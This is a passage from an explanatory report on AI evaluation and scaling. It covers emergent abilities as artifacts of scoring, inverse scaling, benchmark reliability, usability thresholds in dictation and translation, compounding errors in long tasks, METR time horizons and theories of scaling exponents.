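The pairs were meant to prevent shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the nearest noun is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The rules also excluded pairs that simple word associations could solve. They ruled out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

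At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance on the test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1%. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5%, and that November another reached 90.1%. The successful systems were large language models trained first to predict general text and then on puzzles of this kind. Extending the 2016 scores could not have predicted this rise, and the dates alone don't show how much of it came from larger models and how much from the extra training on puzzles.

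Several people had warned that programs might pass without the knowledge the test was meant to measure. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter told Ernest Davis, one of the test's creators, that it would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

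Kocijan and colleagues accept that the critics were right, and that solving these puzzles is no substitute for common sense. They also found a weakness in the rules. Ruling out "simple" word associations depends on which text one counts them in, and the rules never specified that. A model trained on billions of words can pick up associations far subtler than "racecar" and "fast", and the creators had no practical way to check their puzzles against those. The 90% therefore shows that the models had learned to do the task, but it is weak evidence about how they did it. (Whether any score could be evidence of understanding is a separate argument, for a later section.)

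### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases of sudden improvement. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On the MMLU exam, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

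Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers often create the jump by the way they score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, then:

probability of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

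| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The left-hand column shows that the model was already getting most tokens right, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would report that the ability improved suddenly somewhere between 11% and 60%.

The same rule connects the jump to the scaling laws. The loss on each token is −ln p, so the chance of getting a ten-token answer fully correct is e^(−10 × loss). Halving the loss takes the square root of that chance. As the loss per token halves repeatedly from 0.89, the chance rises from 0.01% to 1%, 11%, 33%, 57% and 76%. A smooth power law in the loss thus produces a score that stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A test with 100 questions would almost certainly record the 0.01% chance as a score of zero, so the ability would seem absent when it was only too rare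 to detect.

The reply had good evidence. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave full credit if the model ranked the correct option first and none otherwise.

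But the jump still matters despite this reply, because someone who needs the total of a sum needs every digit to be right, and for them the all-or-nothing score is the right one. The reply also doesn't explain why accuracy per token improves when it does. A model could get more digits right by memorising more sums or by learning to carry, and we couldn't tell which from the curve alone. The product rule also doesn't apply to a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, where the model answers with a single letter.

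### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer took up multiple-choice tests the following year with a different team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, through 12 tests. They traced how a model's raw predictions turn into a score:

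1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it might write next.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, which is either right or wrong.

For every question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step, where 1 means that more compute always went with a higher probability. That share fell to about 40% after the second step, and the third step weakened the correlation further.

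Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly over three wrong ones, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If the rest all goes to one wrong answer, that answer gets 0.6 and the model is wrong. The scaling laws describe the probability of the correct text, but not how the rest is divided.

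Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well, presumably because they have learned which answers sound plausible. For example, the correct option on a question might go from 2% to 4% to 8% as compute grows, while a tempting wrong option goes from 1% to 5% to 6%. The loss on the correct answer would fall steadily, from 3.9 to 3.2 to 2.5, but the model would get the question right, then wrong, then right again.

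These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for how close the model's probabilities are to the correct answer, but it did not restore the link with compute. Smoother scoring therefore removes some jumps but does not make every task predictable, which limits the 2023 reply. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option for each question, but don't know whether such forecasts would hold for larger models. They also cite Du and colleagues (2024), who claim that task scores become predictable only once loss falls below a threshold.

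Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. As Schaeffer's team notes, Gadre and colleagues (2024) found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results of this kind task by task and found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that a scaling law requires. The others were noisy, showed no trend, improved suddenly or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could also change the trend. Most of the models were small, and small models can only guess on many tasks, so the share might be higher for larger models. But forecasters want to use small models because they cost less to train, and 39% is a low success rate for that purpose.

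### When larger models did worse

In June 2022, a group of researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Scaling Laws* lists the prize pool as $250,000. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model had to complete a well-known saying with an unusual last word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the saying better. In another, the model had to answer a question about a familiar symbol, such as π, that had been redefined. Larger models more often failed to apply the new definition.

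Lower loss helps to explain these failures. "Fonder" is the most likely next word in almost every text that contains the saying, so a model that predicts ordinary text better has a stronger tendency to produce it. The instruction makes this case unusual, and unusual cases contribute very little to the average loss.

Many of the declines reversed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose.

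A hypothetical question about which of two animals is *not* a mammal shows how a U-shape can arise. A small model can't distinguish mammals from other animals, so it is right half the time. A medium-sized model can identify the mammal but doesn't process the "not", so it picks the mammal and does worse than guessing. A large model can do both, so it answers correctly. A forecast based only on the small and medium-sized models would wrongly predict a further decline.

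### Saturated tests and unreliable answers

Once models do well on a test, it stops being useful for measuring the returns to compute. Chinchilla's 67.5% on MMLU was a strong result in 2022. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models now exceed 90% on MMLU, too high for the test to separate them properly. MMLU's replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge.

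Another response was to look for questions that ordinary people find easier than models do. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them with a trick. Nine people averaged 83.7%, which is only a rough estimate of human performance because the group was so small. The developers claimed on the test's website that these people had beaten every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out that claim.

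If a model scores 95% on a test, the other 5% may be the model's mistakes or errors in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) addresses this by revising existing tests, then finds the hardest one on which a model scores 100%. Its six mathematics tests range from single operations to high-school problems. A model that solves difficult problems but makes mistakes on simple ones ranks low by this measure, although its average may be high.

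Google researchers built a whole exam around such slips. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The four questions in a family require the same skill but differ in wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in several ways, with these results for the best five:

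| What counts as success | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| One question, one attempt | 96–98% |
| A family, given four attempts | 100% |
| A family, right on every attempt | 85.8% on average |

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that a model gets a family of questions right only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each of the four questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families right. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families right. Its mistakes must therefore cluster on certain questions, which it gets wrong repeatedly but not always. A user could rely on it completely for most families, but would have difficulty knowing in advance which ones are the exceptions.

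Models that otherwise look alike also differ in consistency. Twelve of the models solved between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once in four attempts, but the share they solved every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The weaker models had nearly all the abilities the exam tests but used them much less reliably. The models differ in training as well as size, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to compute.

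Models fail at easy questions less often in general than the exam suggests, because its developers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd. People do less well on the exam than its name suggests. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, even though the developers kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. Neither account gives a human figure for 16 correct answers in a row.

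Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so questions with pictures were at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as those without.

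Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with these visual errors than with text and symbols. This is probably because the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the picture. If it has merged two mugs into one, its count will still be one short however carefully it recounts. In a text problem, the model can reread the words and correct its mistake.

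Models that can crop and enlarge a picture might avoid this, since they can look again. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models image-inspection tools and had them attempt 161 tasks based on scientific images three times each. Models often gave wrong answers even after examining the images at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show whether either would have done worse with less inspection. The top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on only 103 of the 161 tasks.

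## Usability thresholds: when a small gain changes what a system is good for

People put up with a system's mistakes if they are still better off with it than without it. A usability threshold is the level of performance at which this becomes true. A system reaches this threshold when using it and correcting its output takes less time than doing the job some other way. The threshold therefore depends on the user and the alternative as well as the system, so an error rate that makes a system useless to one person may be acceptable to another.

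### The break-even point for dictation

Suppose someone speaks s words per minute and types t words per minute. The recogniser gets a share e of the words wrong, and each error takes c seconds to fix. The time per word, in seconds, is then:

- dictating: 60 / s + e × c
- typing: 60 / t

The two are equal when:

break-even error rate = (60 / t − 60 / s) / c

Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001), in *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, built a model of this kind and measured how long corrections take. Their participants fixed 6.6 words per minute with a keyboard and mouse, or about 9 seconds per word. When they had to repeat the word aloud, they fixed only 2.7 per minute, or about 22 seconds per word, largely because the recogniser got the repeated word right only 35% of the time. For someone who speaks 100 words per minute, those times give these break-even error rates:

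| Typing speed | Fixing errors by keyboard | Fixing errors by repeating the word |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words per minute | 37% | 15% |
| 32.5 words per minute | 14% | 6% |
| 60 words per minute | 4% | 2% |

The typist in the middle row fixes errors by keyboard. With 20% of words wrong, dictation produces 25 correct words per minute, which is slower than typing. With 10% wrong, it produces 40, which is faster. Halving the error rate further would keep raising the speed, for example from 77 to 87 words per minute when errors fall from 2% to 1%, but it wouldn't change this person's choice again because dictation would already be faster. Dictation speed rises smoothly as errors fall, but people's choices change abruptly at the threshold, and the change is largest when many people have similar typing speeds.

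*Usage, performance, and satisfaction outcomes for experienced users of automatic speech recognition* (Koester, 2004) compared how fast 18 people wrote with and without speech. All had used dictation for at least six months because of a physical disability. Of the 11 who typed fewer than 15 words per minute, 10 were faster with speech. Of the seven who typed faster than that, only one was. The recognisers got 15% of words wrong on average, and each error took 23 seconds to fix. With those figures and a speaking speed of 100 words per minute, the formula gives a break-even typing speed of 14.8 words per minute, close to the speed that divided the two groups.

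The match is partly luck. The formula implies that corrections should have taken 85% of the time, but they took 56%, and participants left many errors in the text. Participants also cared about more than time. They used dictation mainly to reduce pain and fatigue, and their satisfaction was unrelated to how fast they could write with it.

### How dictation overtook typing

In 1999 Karat and colleagues at IBM trained 24 people to use one of three commercial dictation programs and compared their dictation with their typing. According to *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003), participants copied text at 32.5 correct words per minute by keyboard and 13.6 by speech. When they composed their own text by speech, the rate fell to 7.8. Four speech-recognition researchers who used the programs for weeks reached 25.1, still slower than the keyboard.

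Correcting errors, rather than speaking, slowed users down. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, the fastest users spoke at 107 words per minute but produced only about 25 correct words per minute. Corrections often failed, and about a third of them fixed errors introduced by an earlier attempt.

Larson and Mowatt's own experiment separates the effect of the correction method from that of the recogniser. Twelve people who were new to dictation each dictated a passage of about 90 words four times, and used a different method to fix the errors each time:

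| Method of correction | Average time to correct |
|---|---|
| On-screen keyboard | 314 seconds |
| Picking from a list of alternatives | 403 seconds |
| Selecting the word with a mouse and repeating it | 411 seconds |
| Selecting the word by voice and repeating it | 1,029 seconds |

Dictating the passage took only 53 seconds. The researchers used a poor microphone to produce more errors, so the totals are higher than normal, but all four methods used the same microphone. The slowest method took more than three times as long as the fastest, with no change in recognition accuracy. Similarly, in an IBM experiment described by Human Factors International, people who could correct with a keyboard and mouse as well as by voice produced 63% more correct words per minute. Developers could therefore bring a dictation system closer to its usability threshold without improving recognition.

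By 2016 speech was well ahead of typing, at least on phones. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016), 24 English speakers and 24 Mandarin speakers each entered 50 short test phrases with an iPhone's keyboard and 50 with Baidu's Deep Speech 2. They could correct the speech transcript by keyboard.

| | Typing, words per minute | Speech, words per minute | Speech before corrections |
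|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 153 | 179 |
| Mandarin | 43 | 123 | 185 |

Corrections lowered the English speed only from 179 to 153, whereas the fastest users in 1999 had lost about three-quarters of theirs. The small keyboard of a phone doesn't explain the reversal, because these students typed faster on it than Karat's participants had on a full-sized one. But the tasks were different. The phrases had about five words and no punctuation, and the room was quiet. Speech also left slightly more errors in the finished English text (0.55% against 0.35%). Two of the researchers worked for Baidu when they planned the study.

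Copying text is also easier than composing it. Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) extended the comparison of speech and typing to people composing their own messages. Speech was still faster, but by a smaller margin, since a faster input method doesn't help anyone think of what to say.

### Transcripts and translations as drafts

Finding a fact in a recorded lecture doesn't require correcting the transcript, so the accuracy threshold is much lower. Around 2006, speech recognisers typically got 40–45% of the words wrong in lectures recorded under ordinary conditions. In *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts* (2006), Munteanu, Penn and colleagues built a system that could produce realistic transcripts with any chosen error rate. They had 48 people answer questions about lectures with a perfect transcript, one with 25% errors, one with 45% errors, and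 no transcript at all.

Transcripts with 45% errors were unsatisfactory, and the researchers concluded that 25% or less would be acceptable. Performance fell in a straight line as errors increased, with no sudden change at 25%. That was the error rate of the better of the two imperfect transcripts, so the limit of what people would accept could lie anywhere between 25% and 45%.

A person who has to deliver an accurate transcript can either correct a machine's version or type everything from scratch. *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* describes an experiment in which 160 online workers transcribed one-minute clips from TED talks. One group started from nothing, and nine groups started from machine transcripts with error rates between 15% and 55%. Editing was faster than typing from scratch only when the error rate was below about 30%.

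The researchers controlled the error rate by changing the recogniser's beam width, which limits how many possible transcripts it considers at once. A narrower beam takes less computing but misses the right words more often, so a modest change in computing could move the same recogniser across the threshold. Further from the threshold, the same change would have made the transcript better or worse without affecting whether it was worth using.

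Editing a translation takes extra work because the translator has to compare the draft with the original before knowing whether anything is wrong. The ALPAC report of 1966 described an early case in which editing the Georgetown project's machine translations in 1962 took slightly longer and cost more than translating in the usual way.

A hypothetical example shows how much checking time matters. Suppose a sentence takes 120 seconds to translate from scratch and 30 seconds to check, and bad drafts must be retranslated from scratch. If half the drafts are good, the average time is 30 + 0.5 × 120, or 90 seconds, which saves 30 seconds per sentence. Now suppose a better system produces good drafts 70% of the time, but its mistakes are so fluent that checking takes 75 seconds. The average rises to 75 + 0.3 × 120, or 111 seconds, so the new system saves only 9 seconds per sentence even though it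 produces far fewer bad drafts.

In general, if bad drafts are useless, the share of good drafts needed to save time must exceed the time it takes to check a draft divided by the time it takes to translate from scratch. This threshold is 25% for the first system and about 63% for the second. Neural translation moved in this direction when it replaced broken sentences with fluent ones, though whether a particular system saves time depends on how quickly its users can spot the errors. Saving time may also reduce quality. In WMT's 2026 ratings, translations that people made from scratch were rated higher than machine output that people had corrected.

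### The habitability gap

Moore (2016) argues in *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* that adding abilities can make a system harder to use. He calls this the "habitability gap" and blames a mismatch between what people expect of a voice assistant and what it can do. A telephone menu that accepts only "yes" and "no" has obvious limits. An assistant that accepts whole sentences leads people to expect that they can say anything, but it can act on only some requests, and they have to find out which by trial and error.

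In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019), Moore points out that people using devices such as the Amazon Echo tended to fall back on stock phrases and a handful of uses that worked for them. This fits his explanation, but people might also have wanted a voice assistant for only a handful of things, in which case they would have used a more capable one the same way.

The dictation experiments give more direct evidence. In Larson and Mowatt's study, the two methods that had people repeat the word differed only in how they selected it. Selecting by voice adds the ability to work hands-free, but it made corrections take two and a half times as long. The recogniser sometimes typed a command into the text as dictation, which gave the user another error to fix. Koester's participants took 61% longer on tasks such as saving and formatting files when they had speech available, and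 38% of those who had a choice never used speech for commands.

The same evidence suggests that designers can reduce the gap. For Microsoft's Tablet PC, Larson and Mowatt's team gave dictation and commands separate buttons, so the software no longer had to infer which one the user meant. Users then stopped compounding errors. This restricted what people could say at any moment, as Moore would expect, but the system as a whole could still do everything it could before.

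Moore also asks whether there is a fundamental limit to conversation between partners as unequal as people and machines. His counterexamples are conversations between adults and children, native speakers and learners, and even people and dogs. These work because the more capable partner adjusts to the other, which is hard to do with a machine whose abilities are unclear. In *Talking with Robots*, Moore (2019) suggests that sharing a physical setting with the machine might help.

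Moore compares the gap with the "uncanny valley", the dip in people's comfort with robots that look almost but not quite human. If the comparison is right, usability should recover once a system can handle nearly everything people say to it. The gap would then be a temporary stage in which more computing brings little practical benefit. The voice assistants he wrote about in 2016 and 2019 were too limited to settle this.

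### Small errors in long tasks

Thresholds become sharper when a task has many steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result, as in all-or-nothing scoring on tests. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps that the system completes half the time is:

length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
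|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it lets the system manage tasks ten times as long. If people pay for work by its length, as they often do with human labour, that small gain could be worth a great deal.

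When p is close to 1, the formula gives a length of about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If ten times the compute removed 11% of the errors per step, the same fraction by which it lowers loss on Kaplan's curve, tasks would become only 12% longer. Testing on long tasks makes a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.1% visible, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve it. For task length to grow exponentially, the error rate must keep halving at regular intervals.

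Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit this picture, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

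Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same. A test with one addition per question would have missed nearly all the benefit of size. The improvement didn't seem to shrink as models grew, but the researchers had at most four sizes from each family, so they did not try to fit a scaling law.

The models also made errors more often as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers that the model could see. When the record had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the more mistakes the models made. Making a model larger did not fix this, but models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

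Another test had models add up many numbers in a single turn and measured the longest sum each could get right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a task five times as long. These models are now more than a year old, and a running total is far simpler than real work, where there may be several good ways to proceed and a worker can notice and undo a mistake. The formula ignores self-correction, so it can be too pessimistic about systems that are good at it.

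### METR's time horizons

METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. On the new set, the time horizon doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

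The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the horizon from about five hours to twelve. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of human work, the update would have lowered that rate from 0.24% to 0.10%. The same progress can therefore look large, as a gain of seven hours, or small, as a drop of 0.14 percentage points in the failure rate. Lewis's objection to the scale concerns this conversion, and it is a good reason not to read the horizon as a measure of ability. But for someone with a seven-hour task to hand over, the horizon is more useful than the failure rate.

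But few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time unless its failures did little harm and were easy to spot. Assuming a constant failure rate, Opus 4.6 would complete tasks of 231 minutes 80% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Even these estimates may be too high, because readers of METR's data have noticed that the 80% horizons, which used to rise in step with the 50% ones, have recently risen more slowly.

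METR's tasks are also mostly about software, where AI companies concentrate their efforts, so the horizons may not carry over to other work. And a problem that takes an expert ten hours may need one difficult idea rather than just more steps. Making fewer mistakes would not help a model that can't find that idea.

### A test on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, which avoids the question of steps and minutes. A project counts as a success if the agent's work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

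A change of that size could come from a small improvement in the underlying skills. If a project consisted of 100 independent steps that all had to go right, raising the success rate per step from 96.4% to 99.1% would raise the project's success rate from almost nothing to 41%. Real projects aren't structured that way, and the newer models differ from the older ones in training and methods as well as computing power.

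The value of a 41% success rate to a client depends on the cost of checking the work, as it does for a translator. If failed work is useless and the price of running the agent is ignored, trying the agent first pays off when checking costs less than 41% of a freelancer's fee. In October 2025, checking had to cost less than 2.5% of the fee, which would have ruled out almost any project that needs a careful look. For many clients, the agents will have become worth trying somewhere between those two success rates. Further gains in accuracy could still leave a client no better off if the remaining mistakes became harder to find, because the client would have to pay for more checking on every project, including those the agent got right.

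## Why returns flatten, and what has restarted them

When a curve of scores goes flat, more computing may or may not move it again, depending on why it flattened. Four causes account for most of the plateaus in speech, translation and language modelling. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible floor | Very different methods and budgets settle at the same level, and the remaining errors are unpredictable | A sentence that could end in "chocolate" or "jazz" |
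| Flawed or saturated test | Systems that tie on this test differ on a new one, or once someone corrects the answers | Switchboard in 2017, MMLU above 90% |
| Exhausted data | More computing on the same data stops helping, but fresh data helps at once | Korean and Dutch speech before the YouTube recordings |
| A method that can't use more | More data and computing help little, but a new method does better with the same data and test | Telephone speech from 2001 to 2011 |

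A floor is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe a perfect predictor. Researchers infer it by extending a fitted curve, and two fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gave 1.69 and 1.82. The floor also depends on how much of the text a model can take into account. In their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after about a hundred tokens, while the transformers kept improving throughout. Someone who had only LSTMs might have mistaken the level where they stopped improving for the limit of the text.

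A developer who has run out of new text can still improve a model somewhat by repeating the old text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on fresh text. Further repeats help less and less, and eventually the extra computing adds nothing.

A curve plotted against time can also flatten because the developer didn't spend more for a while. That possibility matters for OpenAI's loss curve, below.

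### Why the exponents are so small

Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for why returns are poor even when nothing is blocking them. One is based on how rare most knowledge is, and the other on geometry.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out the first kind in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the rule for closing a bracket, and that training picks up the most frequently useful pieces first. Let the piece ranked k-th come up with a frequency proportional to 1 / k^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n pieces still loses out on all the others, and adding up their frequencies gives:

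avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

If the number of pieces a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, α is also the exponent for parameters. With the Chinchilla value of 0.34, halving the avoidable loss takes 7.7 times as many pieces. A piece 7.7 times further down the ranking appears about one-fifteenth as often, so the model needs about 15 times as much text for it to appear equally often. The exponent for data should therefore be smaller, α / (1 + α), or about 0.25.

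This theory explains how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on invented puzzles, some common and some rare. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the loss averaged over all of them followed a power law. The theory's prediction that the exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters has less support. The original Chinchilla fit had exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, roughly as predicted, but in the corrected fit the data exponent is larger (0.366 against 0.348). It is also larger in the 2020 laws. So the simplest version of the theory is probably wrong about data, even if it is right that most of what remains to be learned is rare.

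The geometric explanation started with the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as if it were drawing a map by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells. The error within a cell shrinks with the square of its width and the loss with the square of the error, which gives:

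loss ∝ parameters^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 would mean that text varies in about 12 independent ways (d = 12), and the 2020 exponent of 0.076 would mean about 53. The theory worked best on artificial tasks, where Sharma and Kaplan could set d. For real text, d is hard to measure independently, so a suitable d can explain almost any exponent after the fact.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the geometry of a model's internal representations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each feature it represents, such as "is a verb" or "concerns France", corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. A model with a width of 4,000 has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents far more features than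 that, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly interferes with the others.

The average squared overlap between random directions is 1 / width, so doubling the width halves the disturbance. In a small artificial model, Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss fell in this way for many different distributions of feature frequency. When they discouraged superposition, so that the model represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. This case resembles the theory of rare pieces. They also found heavy superposition in open language models, whose loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

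Their result gives an exponent close to the measured one. A network's parameter count grows as its depth times the square of its width. If depth and width grow in proportion, parameters grow as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1 / width is proportional to parameters^(−1/3). Halving that part of the loss takes eight times the parameters. If the training text also has to grow eightfold, the halving takes 64 times the compute, close to the factor of about 50 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

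If rarity is the obstacle, developers can improve the returns by finding or writing text that covers rare material more often. Such text helps less if the obstacle is crowding, in which case developers need networks that pack features together with less interference. The crowding theory also implies that its power law would end if a network became wide enough to give each feature its own direction.

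### The reported wall, and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* described an OpenAI model, code-named Orion, that improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference the next month he compared data to a fossil fuel because the supply is limited to one internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed the reports, writing on social media that "there is no wall".

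OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, said it had used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and that everything was a little better, though in ways that were hard to point to. It cost $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, the model most people were comparing it with. These are some of the scores OpenAI gave at the launch:

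| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so pretraining was still improving models. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason before answering, did better than GPT-4.5 on science and far better on maths. GPT-4.5's clearest advantage was in recalling facts, as one would expect if extra parameters mainly store rarer facts.

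In *On GPT-4.5* (2025), Mowshowitz tentatively concluded that the model was neither an impressive step nor an "expensive, slow disappointment". He credited it with better verbal intelligence, detailed knowledge and taste, but advised against using it for code or hard reasoning.

A sympathetic reviewer wouldn't have used the model to write code, but OpenAI's own staff judged it by how well it predicted code. According to the software company Weights & Biases, they relied on its loss on internal code that they had kept out of training, because models had often seen the questions in public tests, or close variants of them.

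### OpenAI's loss curve

The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 show what happened to pretraining over these years. The table converts each loss into the average probability of the correct token, e^−loss:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Best models of 2026 | below 0.80 | above 45% | below 2.2 |

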